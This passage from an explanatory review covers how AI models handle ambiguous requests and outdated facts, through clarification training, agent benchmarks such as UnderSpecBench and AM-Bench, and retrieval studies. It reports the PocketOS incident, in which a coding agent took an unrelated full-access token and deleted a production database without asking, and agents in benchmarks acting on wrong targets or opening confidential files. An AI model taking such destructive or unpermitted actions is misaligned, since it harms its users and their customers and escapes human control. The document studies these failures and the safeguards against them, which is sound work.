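If a user asks who voiced Kaa in *The Jungle Book*, a model that has learned only the 2016 film's cast would name Scarlett Johansson, even if the user meant the 1967 film. The model may have learned that the older film exists but not who was in it, in which case it would do better to mention both films. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out interpretations of a question that a model can recognise but not answer.

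### Training a model to ask

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on conversations with a simulated user. Many of the questions were about financial tables. One asked for the amount of an operating loss carryforward when the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. GPT-4o played the user and had access to the intended question.

The model received a reward for the accuracy of its final answer and a smaller one for each useful clarifying question. A frozen reference model measured usefulness by estimating the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward was 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. If the reply "2019" raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the reward is 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33. The model also gained 0.3 for asking at least one clarifying question when the user's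 question was ambiguous, and lost 0.3 for asking none in that case or for asking any when the user's question was clear.

After training, the model scored an F1 of 0.795 on the financial questions, where F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer. The original model scored 0.312 when it answered directly and 0.177 when it was prompted to always ask a clarifying question first. A fairer comparison is with a version trained only on sample conversations, which scored 0.581. That version never asked a clarifying question, although the samples contained them.

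The trained model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its requests would be unnecessary.

A model can be far more selective about when to ask if it has a short list of candidates. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models had to work out which object a user meant. An untrained model's questions did not improve its accuracy, which was 78.2% compared with 79.2% for never asking. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart. One trained version asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one. Another learned to keep asking as long as more than one candidate was left. That rule is hard to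 apply to an open question, which has no list of candidates.

Simulated users may also make training look more successful than it is. Dutta and colleagues found that when a language model plays the user without tight restrictions, it often leaks hints or solves part of the task. Real people can be less helpful. When Ta and colleagues made their simulated user vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash spent almost twice as many turns asking questions and identified the correct meaning slightly less often.

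*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tested a trained assistant with human participants on tasks that started from an image. The trained assistant's results were closer to the intended ones than the untrained version's. It also used about half as many tokens per round (2,698 compared with 5,563) because it did less internal reasoning before replying.

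## What happens when an agent acts on an unclear instruction?

When a chatbot misreads a question, it gives a wrong answer that the user can correct, but an agent can act on its misreading before the user notices. If someone tells an agent to "delete the old backup" and the folder holds three, the agent may delete one before the user learns which one it chose.

Later steps also build on earlier ones. Suppose a job requires ten separate interpretations, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. An agent that follows the chatbot rule for when to ask and when to answer can therefore have more chances to guess wrong and lose more when it does.

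How much a person sees before the agent acts depends on the harness. Some require a person's approval for every command, some approve low-risk edits automatically, and some run everything without approval.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, it lost its production database, the one its customers were using. The AI Incident Database attributes the deletion to a Cursor coding agent, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, that was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes.

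The deletion is well documented because PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, published an account of it. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway one command, which deleted a production storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's website would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used carried it out immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and added the same delay to that interface.

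The events leading up to the command are less certain, because the account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. According to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, he said the agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It took the token from an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, and said he didn't know it could delete data.

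The two companies disagree about tokens and backups. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that every Railway token has full powers and that his newest recoverable backup was three months old. Railway says it keeps separate backups off-site and did offer narrower tokens, though it admits its set-up process didn't make that choice obvious. The recovery of the data supports Railway on the backups, but 30 hours after the deletion the company still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

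Crane also asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed, without checking, that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. A model writes such a reply afterwards from the text of the conversation, so the reply is weak evidence of why it acted. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, and Gizmodo writes only that the agent had "apparently" received the safety rules it listed. One of those rules prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover a deletion request to a hosting company.

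None of these accounts quotes the task that Crane's company gave the agent. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction as underspecified because it did not enforce the limit to staging. That may be right, but no published wording supports it. Crane and Railway agree that nobody had asked for a deletion, so a clearer task description might not have prevented it. The agent did not know whether the live service depended on the volume, and it could have looked this up or asked.

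Newer models can still make such mistakes. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### One task in thirty-two wordings

Incidents don't show how often agents guess, because nobody counts the cases where nothing goes wrong. Ji and colleagues built a benchmark, UnderSpecBench, to measure how often agents do this. It contains 69 families of tasks in running software systems, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documentation.

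Each task comes in 32 wordings, which makes 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify its target (four levels) and whether they place the action on a contained system or a shared production one (two levels). The files, tools and correct action are the same for every wording of a task. In an invented example, a project has four temporary branches, and the user writes "delete the branch temp-login" in one version and "delete the old one" in another.

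The agents worked in isolated containers, with confirmation switched off. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run. It counted a run as a safe success if the agent did the intended thing and nothing more. It recorded a boundary violation if the agent acted on the wrong object or did more than the task required, for instance by deleting the right branch with a command that also removed others.

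Violations occurred in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs in which the agent acted. The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of runs, while the introduction specifies "acted runs". The results show that the introduction is correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, had safe successes in 21.4% of its runs and violations in 27.0%, so it acted in 48.4% of runs and committed violations in 55.8% of those.

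| Harness and model | Safe success, all runs | Violation, all runs | Violation, runs with an action | Asked a question, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

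The headline measure's denominator hides the difference between cautious and reckless agents. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs and committed by far the most violations, yet on this measure it looks the same as Claude Code, which acted in 48%. The share of all runs with violations is more useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent operate on a server.

The rate of safe successes fell most when the target was unclear. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. When the target was vaguest, only 8.6% were, and the agent acted on a wrong object in 75.1%. Making the action vague had a smaller effect, reducing safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%.

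The 8.6% partly reflects how hard the targets were to guess. If four branches fit "the old one" equally well, even a careful agent that guesses will be right only a quarter of the time. How often the agents acted at all is a better sign of recklessness. They acted 70.9% of the time when the target was exact, and still acted 59.5% of the time when it was vaguest.

Signs of high stakes made even less difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. Outright refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. Only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the container may have found little to support the warning, though a person who reads "production" usually slows down before looking at any files.

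Ji and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound, which is hard to accept because three quarters of the wordings made the target less precise and nobody could stop a bad command. An ordinary workplace would have clearer requests and some supervision. The paper also gives no separate result for the one fully explicit wording of each task. About 32% of the actions with an exactly named target still crossed a boundary, so some violations probably have causes other than vagueness. The models tested are small or no longer new.

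### Unstated goals and unstated rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 48 adapted tasks, such as transcribing audio, scheduling a meeting and setting folder permissions. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers paired each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, with each of four harnesses, and ran every pairing three times on each version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

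In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the count as a single integer. The version with an ambiguous goal begins "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." The version with a missing goal includes the file's location and which information is off limits, but not what to do with the file.

The researchers scored completion and compliance separately. An agent completed a task if it produced the required result through the required steps, and complied if it stayed within the task's restrictions. To succeed, an agent had to do both.

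| Version of the request | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. When the context was unclear, agents also used about 67,000 more tokens per run than with the complete request, perhaps because they searched for and compared possible sources.

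The drop in completion overstates how badly the agents behaved, because they got no reply to their questions. An agent that responded to the request with no goal by asking "What would you like me to do with this file?" acted sensibly, but its run counted as incomplete. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the score of each run containing a question with the same agent's average on the complete request. This reduces the drop from 57.2 points to about 42. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the user supplies everything that was missing. Agents asked questions in only about 14% of the runs with incomplete requests.

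Some of the remaining failures are not clearly the agents' fault either. If an agent is asked for "a suitable summary" and submits a paragraph about the file's contents, it has followed the instruction, but it fails because the scoring program checks for a line count.

The compliance figure needs even more careful interpretation because the researchers scored the incomplete versions of the request against the restrictions in the complete one. In the scheduling task, the complete request prohibits protected profiles and validation packets, and the descriptions of two tools warn that they expose private information. The version without constraints removes the prohibition and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the validation packet therefore fails the compliance check for doing something the request suggested.

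The average drop of 73.0 points combines a drop of 94.0 for missing constraints with one of 52.1 for ambiguous constraints. Agents broke the rules in only 1.3% of runs when the request stated them, so the 94-point drop doesn't show that agents disobey. The 52-point drop is better evidence of poor judgement, since those requests still contained some restriction. In the scheduling task, the restriction was a ban on material that was clearly secret, although the rewritten tool descriptions presented the protected files as part of submitting the work.

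An agent that doesn't know about a confidentiality rule can open a confidential file while completing a job, and the breach still matters to the employer. A test that checks only the finished job will pass the agent. Asking for clarification would have raised compliance by only an estimated 4 to 5 points, presumably because an agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists.

GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller version, Luna, had the highest success rates of the five models on complete requests, but came fourth and fifth on the incomplete versions. The ranking was the same in the estimates that allowed for answered questions, so unanswered questions don't explain the reversal. A single success also doesn't show that an agent has understood a vague request. Across the incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts 39.9% of the time, but in all three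 only 11.0% of the time.

### How well do coding agents ask?

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, examined the questions that agents ask. They wrote three unclear versions of each of 750 programming problems, for 2,250 tasks. One version omits the goal, another omits technical requirements, such as a list's sort order, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one, such as "clean up". A simulated user answered the agents' questions from a fixed script.

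The eleven coding agents were told to seek clarification, so the benchmark does not measure whether they would ask unprompted. In their first message, they identified between 54% and 66% of the missing technical requirements. The gap between agents widened over the whole conversation, in which GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements, Claude Opus 4.1 93% and Qwen2.5-Coder 64%.

The researchers also recorded the turn at which an agent obtained each requirement. GPT-5-Coder averaged 1.5 turns because it tended to put several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.4. It might ask about the data type, wait for the reply and only then ask about the sort order. The average excludes requirements the agent never obtained, so it makes agents that give up early look better than they are. The coding tool Aider, running GPT-5, averaged 1.6 turns but recovered only 40% of the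 requirements.

The models in ClarEval are from 2025 or earlier. Its most striking result comes from GPT-4o, released in 2024, which solved 89% of the problems after clarification and 9% without it.

UnderSpecBench measures how often agents ask questions unprompted, and the harness made a large difference. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, perhaps through a dedicated tool, and recommend choosing a harness with such a tool.

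Their own results barely support this advice. The model asked questions three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, but it violated a boundary in 32.6% of all runs, compared with 32.2% in OpenCode. Safe successes were lower in Codex, at 15.5% compared with 25.3%. The extra caution seems to have reduced correct actions without reducing wrong ones. Answering the model's questions might have turned some of those runs into successes, but it could not have prevented violations in runs where the model never asked.

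### Clearer instructions, narrower permissions and confirmation

Clearer instructions take the least effort and have the best experimental support. In UnderSpecBench, agents committed violations in about 54% of all runs with the vaguest targets and about 23% with exactly named ones. We calculated these figures from how often the agents acted and how often those actions went wrong. In AM-Bench, writing down the restrictions raised compliance from 4.7% to 98.7%. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state first what an agent may do and which data it may access.

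But instructions only work if the user foresees the problem and the agent obeys. Someone who asks for help with a login error in staging is unlikely to add "and don't delete the production database". If Crane's account is right, his agent had general rules against destructive commands and deleted the volume anyway. An old note in the agent's memory could also point it to the wrong server, even if the new request is clear.

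Narrower permissions work whether or not the agent understands the request. Railway offers tokens limited to one environment within a project. A token limited to staging could not have deleted PocketOS's production volume, whatever the agent guessed. But somebody has to choose the right limits in advance, and Crane didn't realise how much his token allowed.

Permissions also can't prevent mistakes within the kinds of action they allow. An agent allowed to delete temporary branches can delete the wrong one. The problem is worse for shared settings, such as the rules that direct a website's traffic, because an agent that needs to change one route may be able to change them all. In UnderSpecBench, agents did more than the task required in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks. In the other seven categories, the range was 14.4%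 to 37.6%.

Asking for confirmation lets a person check the agent's interpretation before the agent acts on it. That is worth the interruption before deleting a database, but rarely before renaming a scratch file. If the agent asks about everything, people also learn to approve requests without reading them. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been fine, but a person who approves nearly everything is likely to miss the rare bad one.

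It therefore makes sense to reserve confirmation for steps that are hard to undo, and to define those steps in the harness or the service, since the agents in UnderSpecBench barely reacted to the stakes. The confirmation request also has to show what will happen. Railway's delete command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which a person could easily have approved, whereas "Delete the live customer database" would have been harder to approve. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message. An agent could probably type the name itself, so the text message is safer.

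Neither UnderSpecBench nor AM-Bench tested narrower permissions or confirmation, so the case for these safeguards rests on how they work and on incidents like Crane's. The same is true of delayed deletion, which Railway chose as its remedy. A delay limits the damage from a wrong guess even if nobody spots it beforehand. Crane says he contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have saved his data. It would not have helped if the agent had emailed his customers or read a confidential file. Actions like these can't be undone, so the protection has to come before the agent acts.

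## Does access to search and documents cure outdated answers?

When a fact changes after a model's training cutoff, the new version has to reach the model through its context. Most chatbots can now search the web, and many companies let theirs search private manuals, policies or contracts. Developers call both arrangements retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system looks up documents and adds them to the context before the model answers.

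To give a current answer, the system has to run a search, the search has to return a current document, and the model has to use that document rather than an older one or its stored knowledge. Suppose a fact has changed since the training cutoff, and these steps succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, each given that the previous steps succeeded. The chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 61%. If any failure produces a stale answer, about 39% of answers about that fact will be stale, even though no single step fails more than 20% of the time.

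Perfecting a single step doesn't solve the problem. The rate would rise to 68% if the system always searched when it should, 76.5% if the search always returned a current document, and 72% if the model always used that document. These numbers are invented, and the assumption about failures is harsh, since a model that finds nothing may report that it found nothing. The calculation also omits the harm search can do. A model that would have given the current answer without searching may drop it after retrieving a page from before the change.

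### Deciding to search

Early on Saturday 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro (Fortune, 2026). A little before 9 a.m. in New York, Wired magazine asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why this had happened. It also asked Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the replies. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines had confused the user. Perplexity wrote that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that Claude and Gemini got the news right.

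Wired called such denials expected behaviour, because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff can't be the whole explanation. The Tow Center blamed the way ChatGPT determines when to search, which it called a product defect.

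That argument suggests the cutoff wasn't the only cause, but repeating one question once doesn't isolate the effect of deciding to search, because by 5 January there were also far more reports of the raid online, which made one easier to find. Perplexity may have failed in a different way. A spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which the Tow Center takes to mean that the system used less computing power on it. The reply mentioned late 2025, so Perplexity may have had fairly recent pages but none from that morning.

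Marcus blames the technology itself, telling Wired that "pure LLMs are inevitably stuck in the past", and regards search as an add-on of varying reliability. A couple of hours after Wired's test, ChatGPT gave him the right answer, and he inferred that OpenAI had patched the problem. He offers no evidence of a patch, and the growing number of news reports could also explain the change. He is right about a model without tools, but a product built on a language model can still answer correctly. Claude and Gemini also use language models with fixed weights, and both reported the news that morning.

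Deciding when to search is hard because the system has to judge whether its stored knowledge is enough without information about what has happened since the training cutoff. Searching every time would avoid the problem, but it costs money and slows replies. The companies don't publish the rules their systems use to decide. The drift probe that Elbadry and colleagues trained is one possible way to trigger a search.

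In the Maduro case, the user's question presupposed an event that ChatGPT had no record of. This was a clue that its training data might be out of date, but ChatGPT treated the premise as the user's mistake, much as Gemini 3 had done when Karpathy told it the year. A simple rule would be for models to search before contradicting a user about an event. An unnecessary search would waste only a few seconds, and a necessary one could keep the model from persuading someone that accurate news reports are fake.

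Since 2024, chatbots have improved at answering questions about breaking news. In the hour after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race that July, almost all the popular ones either denied that he had withdrawn or declined to answer, according to the Benton Institute's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots*.

### How often is a news answer out of date?

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published their most recent systematic audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the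 EBU was still citing that figure in July 2026. By then, 10% of people in an international survey used chatbots for news.

The 45% is a poor measure of outdated facts because it includes many other faults. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, affected 31% of answers and largely explain Gemini's rate of 76%, the worst of the four. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, according to the EBU (2025), but this category combines outdated information with invented details, so outdated facts could account for most of the 20% or very little of it.

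Some of the examples are easier to classify. In one stale answer, described by the Greek news site Reporter, Copilot gave the wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary elections because it ignored the May 2025 vote. Other assistants confabulated, making up quotations and links to pages that had never existed. Perplexity wrongly claimed that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had published nothing about a controversy involving Elon Musk, apparently because its search had missed existing articles. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication that produced similar overall results.

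A later study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Shen, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring whether chatbots can find new facts. From 9 to 22 February 2026, it tested six chatbots, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,100 factual questions drawn from BBC News stories published the same day. A chatbot could rarely have answered these from stored knowledge. Accuracy was between 89% and 91% in five of the six regional editions, but 79% in Hindi, where every chatbot did worst.

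An overall success rate of 90% is much better than the 61% in the worked example. If the three steps were equally reliable, each would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time to reach it. The questions may have been easier than most, since stories on the BBC's website usually get plenty of coverage elsewhere, and the BBC's English site was the second most cited source after English Wikipedia. Shen and colleagues also found that seven of the eight most cited sites were primarily in English, which may help explain the lower score in Hindi.

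Another audit from 2026 found many more errors. Forum AI, a start-up, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and reported at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. But the company graded the answers with its own AI model, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The reported figures also don't separate outdated facts from other errors, and an answer of several paragraphs has more chances to contain a mistake than a reply to a single factual question.

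### Finding a current document

New web pages don't replace old ones. A search for a company's chief executive may return last week's announcement alongside ten years of interviews with the previous one.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in a controlled setting. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and used a program and language models to pick out edits that changed a fact. This gave them 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and at least one outdated one. They built a search engine over both old and new versions of the articles and tested it on 10,000 of the questions.

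With ordinary keyword ranking, the top five results included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with an outdated answer for 88%. The researchers then adjusted the ranking to favour newer documents by lowering the scores of older ones. Outdated documents then appeared in the top five for 50% of questions, but current ones fell to 70%, presumably because recently edited pages on other subjects moved above them.

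More sophisticated search also returned outdated passages. Embedding models represent a text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The better of the two embedding models that Ouyang and colleagues tested returned a current passage in the top five results for 73% of questions and an outdated one for 55%. Adding a model that reordered the results raised these figures to 78% and 57%. The old and new versions of a sentence may differ only in a name, so both match the question about equally well.

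The outdated documents in this test were earlier versions of the same articles, so they were unusually hard to tell from the current ones. Outdated pages on the web come from many sites and often look old. Because of this difference, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, the 50% figure is not an estimate for Google.

### When the documents and the weights disagree

Retrieved documents may contradict what the model learned in training, which is called a knowledge conflict. The model should then use whichever source is more recent. A model that always follows the document will give outdated answers when the document is old, and one that always relies on its training will miss newer information.

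A rough calculation shows how an outdated document can override a model's correct stored knowledge. Suppose that knowledge favours the current answer by 9 to 1, and the model treats a document as 20-to-1 evidence for whatever the document states. An outdated document then changes the odds to 9 to 20, and the probability of the current answer falls from 90% to 31%. To avoid this, the model would have to give the document less weight because of its age.

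*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested whether an outdated document can lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly. It used 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. The researchers asked each question first without documents, then with one outdated document. They counted an answer as "poisoned" only if the model had been right before and was now wrong.

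A Llama 3.1 model abandoned 30% of its correct answers, and a Qwen2.5 model 37%, when shown an outdated document under a neutral heading that gave its year. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. Under that instruction, the rates ranged from 17% to 91% across four open models and the four subjects, and were lowest for software. Larger models did no better overall. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so their difficulty was in telling which documents still applied.

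The neutral figures are the fairer measure of the problem, because a model that was told to prefer the document to its own knowledge was following instructions when it did so. But the neutral rates come from only 51 and 53 questions, so each has a standard error of more than 6 percentage points. Each document was also just a short statement of the old recommendation. A real guideline has references, a publication history and sometimes a notice of withdrawal, any of which might have shown the model that the recommendation was out of date.

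The open models in the comparison date from 2024, but a newer model, GPT-5.5, was vulnerable too. It answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers after receiving an outdated document.

Ahmed and colleagues then kept the old document and changed only the question's date. For each of 50 reversals, they set the question once while the guidance was still valid and once after it had ended. The models barely changed their answers, which is understandable because a document from 2019 doesn't show whether its advice ended in 2021 or still holds. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama switched in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models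 improved less.

These scores show that the large models could apply an end date once they had it. But comparing two dates and choosing between two answers is easy, and the models might not do as well with a large set of real documents.

### Old facts in an agent's memory

Some agents keep notes between sessions on facts such as a user's address or the server a project runs on. When the address changes, the agent adds a new note, but the old one may stay in its memory.

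Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* with a benchmark of 455 numbered statements and 100 questions. When two statements conflicted, the higher-numbered one was newer and replaced the other. A search program picked statements for each question, and the model answered from those. When the program supplied 512 tokens of text instead of 64, the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters fell from 45% to 32%, even though the search results included the newest statement every time.

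To find out what caused the errors, the researchers took the 74 questions that had an older conflicting statement and gave the model four statements for each. In one version, these were the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the obsolete statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. With the obsolete statement included, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3's fell from 100% to 87.8%. All 50 wrong answers across the two models gave the old value.

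The result is harder to interpret because the benchmark's updates are deliberately false. For example, an early statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one replaces him with Thomas Kyd. The new statement therefore contradicted the old one and often the model's stored knowledge too. Stored knowledge can't have caused the errors by itself, since the models always answered "Thomas Kyd" when only that statement was present. But the old statement may have caused many of the errors by reinforcing what the models had already learned. An outdated fact that wasn't in the training data, such as a user's former address, wouldn't have that support. Poikarayil and colleagues say that invented names would help separate the effect of the old statement from that of stored knowledge. They also tested only two models, both from the Qwen family and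 neither of them new.

HoH contains a similar comparison that uses true facts. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions correctly when it received the current passage and six irrelevant ones. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant passages, accuracy fell to 80% and wrong answers rose from 5% to 16%.

### Which step fails most often?

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked at all the steps together in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. They tested 13 models, with and without web search, on 144 questions about changing facts taken from three existing tests. Search raised GPT-5.4's score from 49% to 70%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34% to 65% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26% to 49%. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 4 points, reaching 16%.

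These scores are lower than users would usually see. Experts wrote one of the three question sets by revising each question until leading models consistently failed it. GPT-5.4 with search scored 55% on that set but 86% on the set with the most ordinary questions.

The researchers then examined the errors of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They checked whether the search results contained the evidence needed for the answer and, if not, whether the model had searched for the wrong thing or the search engine had missed the evidence. Separately, they reran the model with only the pages that supported the right answer. If it still failed, they attributed the error to how it read the evidence. If it succeeded, they ran it once more with the other search results added, and attributed any failure to distraction by those results. Their automatic labels agreed closely with human checks.

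The models failed to use the evidence more often than they failed to find it, mostly because of distraction. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers counted failures. When search missed the right page, they added it themselves before testing for distraction, so one wrong answer could count as both a failure to find the evidence and a failure to use it. The two models tested were also strong and had good search tools. GPT-5.4 did substantially worse when the researchers replaced its built-in search with an outside tool, so retrieval may be the main problem for a company with a poor search engine.

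### When the newest document is the wrong one

Hu and colleagues noticed that in two existing tests, including HoH, nearly all the misleading documents are older than the correct one, so a model could pass by always choosing the newest document. They therefore built a second test with fixed sets of documents that include other kinds of misleading documents.

| Documents in the context | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
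|---|---|---|---|
| Only pages supporting the right answer | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Outdated pages added | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| The same, with redated and fabricated pages | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

A newer page can mislead because it covers a slightly different question. In one example, an older page lists two sound engineers as tied for the most Album of the Year awards, while a page from 2026 lists Taylor Swift as having the most among artists. The 2026 page is irrelevant to someone who wants the record among all winners, although it looks like an update.

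Websites also republish old articles under new dates to attract clicks, so a page with a recent date may be outdated. The researchers imitated this by changing the dates on outdated pages without changing the text. They also created false pages by replacing names in correct ones. The models seem to have relied heavily on surface details such as dates and web addresses. Swapping the dates of outdated and correct pages reduced accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, and swapping the web addresses of correct and false pages reduced it by 23.6 points.

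With 144 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the small differences between models in the table mean little. The fabricated pages may also have made some questions impossible to answer, though two people checked 30 of the questions and found none that were.

The newest document can be the wrong one to use. To answer who was governor of the Bank of England in 2014, a system needs a page that covers that year. A newspaper may report a law months before it takes effect, and the older law applies until then. If a company withdraws a faulty software update, the instructions for the previous version become correct again.

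### Answer keys that have gone out of date

Tests of factual knowledge can also go out of date, and then they penalise a system for finding the right answer. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five popular tests, released between 2017 and 2023, against the web in July 2025. The answer key was outdated for between 24% and 64% of the questions whose answers can change. One key still listed China as the most populous country, although India now has more people. Depending on the test and the model, 8% to 24% of replies to such questions were up to date but marked wrong.

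The 64% is for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and seems too high to come from ageing alone. Even an answer key filled in by tossing a coin would disagree with the current answers only about half the time. The researchers' automatic lookup probably made some mistakes, since the answers it extracted matched the evidence in only about 90% of the samples they checked.

BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, and some of the passages are outdated. Without the passages, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters agreed with the current facts more often than with the old answer key, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passages, it agreed with the old key more often, by 12.2 points. Scoring against the old key can therefore give a model credit for repeating an outdated passage.

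The eight models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, but the problem with answer keys doesn't depend on the model. Hu and colleagues checked the keys of their three source tests by hand and found that 86% of the errors came from facts or web pages that had since changed.

### Filtering by date, ranking by date and marking what has ended

A date filter is the simplest safeguard, and how well it works depends on how long the facts last. Suppose the system accepts only pages from the last *w* months, pages appear at a steady rate and are correct when written, and facts last *m* months on average. The share of accepted pages that are out of date is then

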